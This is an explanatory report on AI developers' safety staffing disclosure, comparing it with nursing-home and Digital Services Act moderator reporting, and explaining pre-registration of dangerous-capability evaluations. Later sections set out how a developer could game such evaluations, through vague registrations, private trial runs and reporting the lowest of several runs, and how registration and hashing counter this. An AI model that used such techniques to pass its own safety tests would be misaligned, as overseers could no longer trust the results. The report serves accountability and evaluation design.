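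Former employees are better placed to know who did what. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by that August. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, also reports 14 departures out of about 30, but it may be repeating the same estimate, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, and those who left unhappy with a company's approach to safety may be strict about which colleagues they count as safety staff.

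Putting the figures for OpenAI side by side shows how easily they could mislead:

| Date | Who was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence | About 30 | Kokotajlo, in Fortune |
| May 2024 | Remaining members of the Superalignment team | About 25 | Kahn |
| 2025 | Technical safety researchers, in full-time equivalents | 15 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
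| February 2026 | Members of the Mission Alignment team | 7 | Intelligibberish |
| March 2026 | Safety staff, with no definition | About 200 | Mentat |

Each row of the table counts a different group of OpenAI staff, so the rows don't form a single series. Reading them as one would wrongly suggest that the company's safety staff fell by three-quarters and then grew almost thirtyfold in a month. A critic could quote the 7 and the company the 200 without either of them lying.

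*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within the same week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned that month. A public resignation can tell outsiders why someone left, which a staffing table would not. But the press doesn't cover researchers who leave without a public statement, or most new hires, so outsiders cannot calculate a departure rate from news reports.

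Job advertisements show where a company intends to grow. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed open roles at four developers and found that the share in sales and related work had risen over a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. The combined share of all other work, including safety, therefore fell at both companies. Advertisements are a poor guide to the size of existing teams, though, since one advertisement may lead to several hires or to none.

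Another option is to measure research instead of people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of companies' research that concerns safety, and makes its code available so that others can repeat the analysis. It warns that this measure is a doubtful guide to what it is meant to capture. Companies choose what to publish, and they have good commercial reasons to keep research on more capable models secret. A developer that published all its safety research and little else would have a high safety share, even if most of its researchers worked on something else.

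All of these methods can distinguish a company with a few safety staff from one with a hundred or more. But none could reliably detect a small change, such as a fall from 4 to 3 per cent in the share of staff working on safety, which regular disclosure would reveal.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times. In October 2024, five months after dissolving the Superalignment team, it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company, and other members moved to different teams.

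In February 2026, OpenAI closed its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to keep the company's work in line with its stated aim of benefiting humanity. According to Intelligibberish, the team's seven members moved to other parts of the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist, a role studying how the world will change in response to AI.

OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey describes the structure a few months later, when Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems and Mia Glaese led Alignment. The list of subteams and projects began with "Preparedness", OpenAI's name for its work on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

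In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into its research organisation. An August report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team is disputed. Such a dispute can arise even when everyone is telling the truth, because members of a disbanded team may keep running the same tests. OpenAI's survey answer listed dangerous-capability evaluations separately from preparedness, so disbanding the preparedness team would not necessarily end those evaluations.

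A merger of this kind can let safety researchers work alongside the people training a model, so they can test it earlier and are more likely to get their fixes adopted. But their managers may then also be responsible for delivering the model on time, and fewer senior leaders may have safety as their only job.

### What a staffing table would have settled

Suppose that OpenAI published a staffing table every quarter, and that its preparedness team had 40 members at the end of June 2026. The number is invented. If the company had then disbanded the team, the September table could have looked like either of these:

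| | 30 June | 30 September, if everyone kept doing the same work | 30 September, if half changed to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the preparedness team | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff who mainly test for dangerous abilities | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Former team members now in non-safety work | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first row is the same in both cases, and a report about a disbanded team describes only that row. The second and third rows would show whether the company had reduced the work. If OpenAI had kept everyone on the same tests, those rows would also have helped it, because it could have cited a figure based on a definition it had chosen before the dispute.

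The table would have come too late to settle the argument in August, because the September quarterly count would not appear before October. The numbers would also depend on how the company classified people in the merged organisation who both tested models and worked on improving them.

For the earlier reorganisations, the table would have been most useful in 2024. It could have shown how many former Superalignment members still worked on safety six months after the team closed, how many had moved to other work and how many had left OpenAI. It would not have shown whether they had enough computing power, which some of them said they lacked.

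Published staffing figures would have shown very little about the closure of the Mission Alignment team. Its seven members made up less than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's 4,500 staff. If they were among the 200 safety staff and all moved to other work, the share of staff working on safety would have fallen from 4.4 to 4.3 per cent. They might not have been counted as safety staff at all, since their job was to watch over the company's mission and did not necessarily involve testing models or reducing particular harms. Any argument that the closure mattered has to rest on what the team did rather than its size.

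A staffing table also would not show who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models.

A regularly published table would show much better whether safety staffing keeps up as a company grows. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, adding staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI began with 200 safety staff and hired no more, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent, even if it closed or merged no teams.

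## What compulsory staffing disclosure did in nursing homes and on social media

US nursing homes and Europe's largest online platforms must regularly publish the kind of staffing figures that AI developers withhold. Outsiders have learned a lot from these figures, although changes in how staff are counted have sometimes misled them.

### Nursing homes: from self-reports to payroll records

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest US public health insurance programmes, rates nursing homes from one to five stars to help families choose between them. The rating depends partly on staffing. CMS used to rely on staffing figures that the homes themselves reported for the two weeks before an inspection. Inspectors came unannounced but roughly once a year, so a home could guess when to put extra nurses on the rota.

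The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required better data. CMS began collecting payroll-based records in 2016 and has used them in the star ratings since April 2018, according to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Every quarter, each home submits the hours its staff worked each day, and CMS adjusts for the number of residents. If nurses and aides at a home with 100 residents work 385 hours in a day, the home provides 3.85 hours of care per resident. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that same average across about 15,650 homes tracked from 2017 to 2018.

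*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used a year of payroll records to compare each home's daily staffing with the level CMS expected for its residents' care needs. Lagasse's *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* reports that more than half of the homes met that level less than 20 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of homes almost never met the expected level for registered nurses, the most highly trained group, Grabowski said in the McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*.

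The study also found that staffing rose before and during annual inspections and fell afterwards. This helps explain why the homes' own figures were higher than the payroll figures 70 per cent of the time, as Kacik (2019) reported in *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations*. A home could produce such a gap by accurately reporting two unusually well-staffed weeks.

Daily records also revealed shortages that averages hide. Williams and colleagues found that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38 per cent lower. *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care* (2023), which covered 93 per cent of US homes, concluded that regulators should look at both a home's average staffing and how often it falls below its usual level. A yearly count of AI safety staff would likewise miss temporary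 shortages, such as those created if a developer lent its testers to product teams in the weeks before each launch.

### Whether staffing rose or only the figures changed

Payroll records made staffing figures harder to inflate, but it is less clear whether they led homes to hire more nurses. The average of 3.85 hours in 2017–18 compares with 3.76 hours in 2022, according to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* (2026). Disclosure therefore did not produce a lasting rise in the average. It could still have prevented a larger fall, since the COVID-19 pandemic came in between. This is hard to test because the rules covered homes nationwide, which left no obvious comparison group without disclosure.

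There is better evidence about a penalty that CMS attached to the figures. In 2018 it announced that a home with no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter would drop to one star for staffing. *Some nursing homes' reported staffing levels in 2018 raise concerns*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the number of homes reporting days without a registered nurse fell by 27 per cent after the announcement. But the number reporting days on which a registered nurse worked for less than the federally required eight hours rose by 7 per cent.

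The inspector general interpreted these trends as an overall improvement, but they also suggest that some homes did just enough to avoid the penalty. Suppose a home had no registered nurse on ten days in a quarter. It could keep its stars by bringing one in for an hour on four of those days, though it would still break the eight-hour rule on all ten. Its residents would be slightly better off, but the drop from ten days without a nurse to six would make the improvement look much larger than it was.

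CMS used the payroll data only to inform consumers, not to enforce the eight-hour rule, even though the data showed probable violations. The inspector general counted 900 homes that reported between 16 and 29 days below required staffing levels in 2018, and found that a home's daily staffing often did not match its star rating.

Even payroll data can yield different totals. NursingHome411's *Nursing Home Update* (2020), from an advocacy group, put average care at 3.37 hours per resident in late 2019, including 0.42 hours from registered nurses. Williams and colleagues had found 0.66 hours from registered nurses less than two years earlier. Homes are unlikely to have lost a third of their registered nursing in that time, so the difference probably comes from whether the count includes nurses in administrative jobs. Similarly, *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) found that the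 official measure of staff turnover misses a growing number of short-term workers.

### Moderators by language under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), Article 42 requires these platforms to report the "human resources" they dedicate to content moderation for their EU service, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe their moderators' qualifications, training and support, and publish a new report at least every six months.

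X, formerly Twitter, published its first report in November 2023, a year after Elon Musk bought the company. Its later reports make it possible to follow the size of its moderation team:

| Report | Moderators | Change from the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2,294 | |
| April 2024, as first published | 1,849 | −19% |
| April 2024, as revised on 31 May | 1,726 | −25% |
| October 2024 | 1,275 | −26% |
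| April 2025 | About 1,486 | +17% |
| October 2025 | 1,352 | −9% |
| February 2026 | 1,059 | −22% |

The first figure comes from DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), and the original figure for April 2024 comes from Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. For April 2025, Social Media Today reported only that X had added 211 moderators, so that month's total is an estimate. The last figure comes from the first report on a new EU template and may not be fully comparable with the others, but no plausible change in counting would explain a fall of more than half.

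The reports also allow a rough estimate of departures. X's October 2024 *DSA Transparency Report* listed 422 moderators who had been in their current role for less than a year. If X had 1,275 moderators in total, about 850 had been in their role for longer, so roughly 1,400 of the 2,294 moderators in the first report had left or changed roles, although the total had fallen by only 1,019. The estimate is approximate partly because the rows of X's experience table add up to 1,329, which is 54 more than its stated total.

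The language figures are much harder to follow because X changed how it counted speakers. The first report listed 81 German speakers, but it also listed all 2,294 moderators as proficient in English, so a person could appear under more than one language. By October 2024, X was counting each moderator once under a primary language and listing secondary languages separately. It then had 69 moderators with German as their primary language and 71 with German as a secondary one. The number of German speakers fell by 12 if the original 81 is comparable with the primary figure alone, or rose by about 59 if it is comparable with the two figures combined.

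### How the European Commission responded

The Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, was already investigating X's content moderation. On 8 May 2024 it demanded details and internal documents about X's moderation resources within nine days. It said it did so because X's latest report showed almost 20 per cent fewer moderators and coverage of seven EU languages, down from 11 (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). The Commission could fine X for an incorrect or misleading answer.

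On 31 May, X revised its figures. The new table in its *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) listed one or two moderators each for Bulgarian, Latvian and Polish, three of the four languages that had disappeared. It also listed no Dutch speaker and 123 fewer moderators than X had first reported. X did not explain the changes in the report, but the timing suggests that the Commission's questions prompted it to recount.

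Euronews (2024) reported X's defence that automated tools were more effective than human moderators. The company's data partly support this. From October 2023 to March 2024, users appealed against 1.5 per cent of automated decisions, and X reversed 17 per cent of those it reviewed on appeal. Users appealed against 7.2 per cent of human decisions, and X reversed 9.3 per cent of those it reviewed. X therefore reversed about 26 of every 10,000 automated decisions and 67 of every 10,000 human ones. However, almost all the automated account suspensions were for spam and platform manipulation, and spammers may rarely appeal, so the comparison does not show that software handled difficult cases better.

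The relationship between staffing and speed was also weak. In its disclosure for April to September 2024, X listed no Dutch speakers, yet the typical report of illegal or harmful speech from the Netherlands took 2.8 hours to resolve. The typical report from France took 5.6 hours, although X had 67 moderators whose primary language was French. A quick decision can still be wrong, especially if the moderator relies on machine translation.

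The Commission's request did not stop the cuts. The Act sets no minimum number of moderators, so a falling count is evidence for an investigation but does not itself break the law. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for cutting moderators. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its transparency and data-access duties (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

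### Comparing one platform with another

X's falling numbers would be less damaging if every platform had made similar cuts, and TikTok also made large ones. Its EU moderation staff fell by about 41 per cent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

Comparing the size of the teams is harder. In the spring of 2024, TikTok reported moderators who worked specifically on the EU, while X and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave totals that also covered other regions. Social Media Today divided EU users by these totals and found about 60,000 users per moderator at X and 17,600 at Meta, a ratio of more than three to one. With worldwide users, the figures were about 297,000 and 200,000, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. X had fewer moderators per user either way, but the size of the gap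 depended on which users were counted.

Researchers still learned things that the platforms had not volunteered. A study by the Oxford Internet Institute and other universities found that 16 million of X's EU users, or 14 per cent, had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users. The researchers could find these gaps because the law required a breakdown by language, since even a large total can include nobody who reads a language such as Estonian.

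INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* compared four companies' reports from before the EU's common template and found no common definitions and no clear information on outcomes by country or language. Outsiders could count a platform's Polish-speaking moderators without being able to tell whether hate speech in Polish stayed online. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, EU rules have standardised the reports' format, content and reporting periods since 2025, and platforms published the first reports on the common template in February 2026. The template may fix some of these problems.

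### Australia's legal notices to X

The EU reports also began too late to record X's biggest cuts. No such reports existed when Musk took over in October 2022, so the total of 2,294 reported a year later became the baseline. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained the earlier figures by asking for them directly.

The regulator can send a company a legal notice to ask how it protects users, and can seek civil penalties if the company does not answer. It sent one to X on 21 June 2023, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. In the previous year, the regulator had received more complaints about online hate on Twitter than on any other platform, while the company had cut its workforce from 8,000 to 1,500.

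The regulator published X's answers in January 2024. Comparing the period before the takeover with the period after it, they showed these reductions:

| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | 30% |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | 45% |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators directly employed by X | More than half |
| Public policy staff | Almost 80% |

The two trust and safety totals come from ZDNET's *Australia slams Twitter (now X) for 80% cut in trust and safety*, and the others from eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X had previously given only estimates. TRT World's *Musk's X sheds over 1,000 staff from teams combating online hate* (2024) reported that the company had lost more than 1,000 people from teams responsible for stopping abusive content.

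The breakdown was more revealing than the total. X had lost 30 per cent of its safety staff and four-fifths of the engineers who would build software that might have helped it manage with fewer people. A combined total for an AI developer's content-policy staff and researchers could hide a similar loss.

X paid no penalty for the cuts themselves, because Australian law did not require it to employ a set number of safety staff. In October 2023 the regulator fined X about $388,000 over its answers to a separate notice about child sexual abuse material. X argued that its duty to answer had ended when Twitter merged into a new company, but Australia's Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024. If X had won, a company could have avoided answering the regulator's notices by reorganising itself.

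### What made the figures useful

Large changes were detectable even without a perfectly fixed definition. X altered its language categories and lowered one total by 123 people, or about 7 per cent, but readers could still see that the team had shrunk by half. The definition matters far more when the change is small, such as a fall in an AI developer's safety share from 4 to 3 per cent. A revision the size of X's would account for roughly a quarter of that fall.

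Repeated reporting allowed outsiders to notice the fall in moderator numbers at X without knowing how many moderators the company needed. The one-off Australian notice gave a better picture of the takeover because it included figures from before the takeover and counted engineers separately from other staff, but it could not show whether X later rebuilt its teams. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by reporting regularly and including figures for the previous few years in its first report.

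An independent record was most valuable in nursing homes, where payroll data showed that self-reported staffing figures were usually too high. The Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits, but platforms' reports under the Act are not drawn from payroll in the same way. The errors in X's reports came to light because the totals did not add up or a regulator asked questions. If an AI developer published a wrong but consistent figure, outsiders would probably not notice unless an auditor could compare it with payroll records.

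Publication alone seems to have had little effect on staffing. Nursing homes changed their behaviour most clearly when CMS tied a penalty to a specific number, and they responded to exactly that number. The Commission and the Australian regulator could compel X to answer questions, but not to hire moderators. They got better information while X's moderation team kept shrinking.

### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

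Nursing care is part of what a nursing home is meant to provide, and a moderator directly decides whether a post stays up, but safety research at an AI developer affects safety less directly. One researcher may spend two years on a method that fails, while another finds one that every developer adopts. Halving a research team could therefore have a large effect or none, depending on who left, whereas halving a home's nursing hours will almost certainly harm its residents.

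CMS can also estimate how many hours of care a home should provide, because it knows how much help the residents need and has data on thousands of homes. Using such data, Williams and colleagues found that homes with better inspection and quality ratings had more staff. But nobody can calculate an expected number of safety researchers in the same way, because there are far fewer frontier developers and the worst harms their safety staff work to prevent have not happened.

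The comparison works better for staff who test models for dangerous abilities before release. Their work resembles moderation in that each new model creates a definite task, which too few people may rush or leave partly undone. A developer could publish the hours its testers spent on each model alongside its yearly headcount. Those hours would be the nearest equivalent to hours of care per resident, and would show whether testing time was shrinking as releases became more frequent.

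## How pre-registration of an AI evaluation works

A pre-registration constrains an AI developer only if an outsider could tell from the registered plan and the results whether the model passed.

### What a registration contains

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. One of its tests consists of 40 written questions. Each describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to find the fault. A full registration for this invented test could look like this:

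| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The fully trained model, by its internal version number, before the developer adds safeguards |
| Claim tested | The model is worse than a virologist with a PhD at finding faults in failed experiments |
| Tasks | 40 open-ended questions by outside virologists, which the developer has not seen |
| Elicitation effort | Three engineers spend two weeks improving prompts and tools on 20 separate practice questions, then freeze them |
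| Number of runs | Five runs of all 40 questions, giving 200 answers |
| Scoring | Two virologists mark each answer right or wrong, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | One retry after a technical fault, then the answer is dropped; refusals count as correct |
| Threshold | 50% of valid answers correct, which is the average score of 15 virologists without AI help |
| Decision | Below 50%: release with standard safeguards. 50% or more: no release until stronger safeguards are in place |
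| Deviations | The model report lists every change, its date, the reason, who had seen results by then, and the score under the original plan |

The model version matters because developers often test several versions before release, and earlier versions are often less capable than the one the public receives (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Software can enforce the registered version. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a program that checks the model's identifier after every request and stops if it is wrong. A developer that registers before training ends cannot name the final version, so it needs a rule for choosing one. The template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* requires a rule precise enough for a third party to decide which models qualify.

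Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, is the hardest field to specify in advance, because engineers don't know which prompts work best until they have the model. The same template requires the full text of the prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, instead registers guidelines for finding prompts and settings and leaves out the final versions, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The invented registration follows the institute's approach but also sets a minimum for staff and time. Without that minimum, a team could spend one afternoon on prompts, get a low score and report that the model is safe. The institute also keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks, because tuning on the test tasks can make a model look more capable than it is.

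The number of runs is unclear unless the registration also defines a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

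Exclusions can change a result without anyone altering a score. If the model refuses to answer 30 of the 200 questions and the team marks those answers wrong, the score could fall by up to 15 percentage points. The model may still have the knowledge, and a user who gets round the refusals could obtain it. Counting refusals as correct gives the team a reason to deal with them before the test.

The decision field connects the test result to what the developer does. Without it, a developer could report that its model had crossed the threshold, release the model anyway and still have followed its registration.

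Some researchers already report deviations in a way that developers could copy. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, has a table that lists every registered analysis with any deviation from it, or "none recorded". *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lists each amendment with the runs that had not yet taken place when the researchers made it, so readers can tell which results could not have prompted the change. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter rule that an unreported deviation voids the registration.

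### PREP-Eval step by step

The PREP-Eval protocol, by Carro and colleagues, has six phases, with registration at the end of the third:

1. **Goals.** The team states why it is running the test, what it will measure and what would count as success. It also lists its resources, constraints and risks. In the invented case, the purpose is to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.
2. **Design.** The team compares the available methods, chooses one and specifies how it will analyse the data. It has to justify the choice by more than the method's popularity.
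3. **Plan.** The team writes the plan, circulates it for comment and files it in a repository that date-stamps it.
4. **Data collection.** The team can try the test on a small sample and fix any problems, recording what it changes. It then runs the full test.
5. **Analysis.** The team looks for unexpected patterns, carries out the planned analysis and checks how uncertain the results are.
6. **Conclusions.** The team interprets the findings, reviews what went wrong and files a final report that explains every deviation.

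The team runs the small-sample trial after registration, so any resulting change counts as a deviation. If the trial came first, the team could learn roughly what the model scores and set the threshold just above that.

The fifth phase carries more risk because the protocol lets the team adjust its analysis after a first look at the data. Dropping two questions is reasonable if their answer keys turn out to be wrong. But if the model scored 51 per cent, dropping two questions that it got right could bring it below the threshold. Readers can judge such a change much more easily if the report also gives the score under the original plan.

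Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval for many kinds of AI test, and a frontier developer would need to add to it. It does not cover in detail how to use results to decide on a release, so the developer would have to take the decision field from its safety framework. Carro and colleagues also advise teams to leave sensitive or irrelevant details, such as team members and exact timelines, out of the registered version. For a dangerous-ability test, however, the time available is relevant, because a rushed team may fail to bring out what the model can do. Belfield's proposal that developers announce how many weeks of testing they plan depends on disclosing the timeline.

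### What STREAM and Evaluation Cards add

STREAM is a standard for the report that a developer writes after testing. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria, mainly for chemical and biological tests that use a fixed set of questions. A reviewer awards one point, half a point or no points for each criterion. The score measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a poor test can still score highly if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

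Under one criterion, a report earns half a point if it states whether a score on each test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence and state whether the developer defined them before or after running the test.

Another criterion applies to the developer's overall conclusion about risk. To earn half a point, the report must describe what evidence would have falsified that conclusion. For example, a developer that places its model below a capability threshold has to say which results would have placed it above. The report earns the full point only if it also states whether the developer had pre-registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party.

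McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional developer that shares its conditions with the British and American government testing institutes beforehand. It will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions are met, which anyone with the results can check by counting. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that more than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

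Read literally, the criterion rewards developers more for disclosing whether they pre-registered an interpretation than for pre-registering it. A developer that wrote "we did not pre-register this interpretation" in its report would seem to earn the full point, though it would be admitting in print that it had made no prior commitment. A developer that said nothing would lose at most half a point on this criterion.

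*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, has a more detailed checklist, drawn from a review of 52 papers. It recommends registering twice. The first comes before anyone builds the test, and covers what the test will measure, which types of task it will use and how its developers will select them. The second comes after the test is ready but before anyone runs it, and covers the hypotheses, methods, thresholds, decision rules and acceptable deviations. Evaluators should also record the score they expect and commit to the comparisons they will report. During the run, they should log each deviation with a time and a reason.

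The expected score would be a useful eleventh field in the invented registration. If the developer predicts 45 per cent and the model scores 20, the model may be weaker than its makers thought, or a fault such as a broken search tool may have lowered its score. The team would then have a reason to investigate a low score that it might otherwise have welcomed.

The researchers who wrote the checklist also built an online tool that gathers published test results, but they left these pre-run commitments to separate registration systems. They limited the tool to information that is likely to appear in published documents because they feared that evaluators would not adopt one that required more. Current reporting suggests that this was realistic. The tool covers about 100,000 results from 5,816 models, and 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and measure lack at least one basic setting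 needed to repeat the test. To pre-register, many developers would have to publish details before a test that they now omit even when they report the results.

### How choosing afterwards changes the odds

Suppose that the model in the invented test has a 55 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. Its true ability is above the 50 per cent threshold, so the test ought to raise the alarm. On one run of 40 questions it would get 22 right on average, but its score would vary by chance. It falls below 50 per cent if it gets 19 or fewer right. The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible number of right answers, and adding up those from 0 to 19 gives:

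P(19 or fewer right) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40−k), for k = 0 to 19, ≈ 0.213

C(40, k) is the number of ways the model can get exactly k of the 40 questions right. A developer that runs the test once and reports the result would therefore wrongly clear this model about 21 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test five times and may report whichever run it likes. Each run has a 78.7 per cent chance of scoring 50 per cent or more. The chance that all five do so is 0.787^5, or about 30 per cent. In the remaining 70 per cent of cases, at least one run falls below the threshold, and the developer can report that one:

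| Runs to choose from | Chance that the lowest score is below 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 91% |

The score the developer reported would be genuine, but a reader who saw only that score could not tell that four others existed.

The invented registration uses the same five runs but commits the developer to reporting the average. The model would then pass only if it got 99 or fewer of the 200 answers right, which has a probability of about 7 per cent. Depending on the reporting rule, five runs can therefore make the test a third as likely as a single run to clear this model by mistake, or more than three times as likely. The developer could reduce the risk further by registering a pass mark of 45 per cent, which the model would score below only about 0.2 per cent of the time. However, a model whose true ability was just under 50 per cent would then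 usually fail as well.

Kaur measures a test's value by how much one result should shift a reader's belief between acceptable and elevated risk. A model that solves 30 per cent of the questions would almost always pass. On a single registered run, it is nearly five times as likely to pass as the 55 per cent model. On the registered average, it is about 15 times as likely. If the developer may pick the lowest of five runs, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so a pass should shift the reader's belief very little.

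These calculations assume that every answer is independent. If the model always solved the same 22 questions and always failed the other 18, every run would score 55 per cent, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so picking the best of several runs would raise the score less than the table suggests. But a developer can also choose among prompts, sets of questions and scoring rules, which may change the score far more.

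### What zero failures can show

Some tests check for a failure that should never happen, such as a model giving dangerous instructions. Even if no failures occur in n independent trials, the true failure rate p may still be above zero. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, because at any higher rate, n trials would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

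In Kaur's example, a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, which puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses at 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. That may be reassuring for a minor harm but not for a catastrophic one. A model that failed once in every 1,000 prompts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

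Similar prompts weaken the result. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a group, the test provides only about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 2 per cent.

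Choosing which results to report after seeing them is a problem here too. A model with a true failure rate of 0.6 per cent, just above Kaur's bound, has a 4 per cent chance of a run with no failures. If the developer can report the best of five runs on different prompts, the chance rises to 20 per cent. The registration also has to fix the number of trials, because otherwise the team could stop before the first failure.

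### Registering hazardous tests without publishing them

When an evaluation's questions and answers are too dangerous to publish, a developer can deposit the full plan with a trusted third party, such as a government testing institute. The third party dates the plan and later checks it against the results. McCaslin and colleagues accept a similar arrangement for reporting, in which a developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body and includes a statement from that body.

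A competent third party can also read the plan in advance and object to a vague threshold. But the public still has to trust that third party, and the deposit does not rule out that the developer had already run the test in private or left a different plan with someone else.

The other method is to publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a document. SHA-256, a common type, turns a text of any practical length into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code. The developer publishes the code before the test and later shows the document to an auditor, who recalculates the code. If the two codes match, the developer has not changed the text since publishing the code. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical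 Worlds* automated this check with software that recalculates each plan's code whenever anyone changes the project's files.

A hash can reveal a short text. If the document contains only "threshold: 50 per cent", an outsider could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this. The developer could also hash the threshold and the questions separately, so that it can reveal the threshold while keeping the questions secret. The developer should publish the hash somewhere it does not control, because a company can change the dates on its own computers.

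A matching hash does not show that the plan was good, since outsiders could not read it before the test. It also does not show that the developer followed the plan or that there was only one plan. If the result was embarrassing, the developer could refuse to reveal the plan. Combining the two methods solves this last problem, because the third party has a copy to check. The public hash prevents the developer and the third party from replacing that copy unnoticed. Even together, the two methods would not reveal a private trial run.

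### How a developer could get round its registration

The easiest way to get around pre-registration is to register a vague plan, since almost any result is compatible with a promise to "assess whether the model provides meaningful help". A developer can prevent this by registering a decision rule that requires no further judgement. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* has a rule with three possible verdicts, which the researchers apply in a fixed order. If the result is neither a pass nor a clear negative, they have to name the obstacle and say what would remove it. A developer could check its own rule by giving the plan and some made-up scores to two outside reviewers. If they reached different verdicts, the plan would need more detail.

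It is harder to stop a developer from running private trials and then registering whichever setup gave a low score. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* measured how well registering a setup before the model exists protects against this. The researchers tried 11 setups, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models. In one task, the models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a collection from 2020. Public language models were not yet widely available then, so the researchers presumed that people had written all the reviews and that a setup labelling many as AI-written had produced a false finding. In 74 per cent of cases, a setup that produced a false finding with one model did not produce one with the next model released. The figure was 73 per cent in a second task, about diets.

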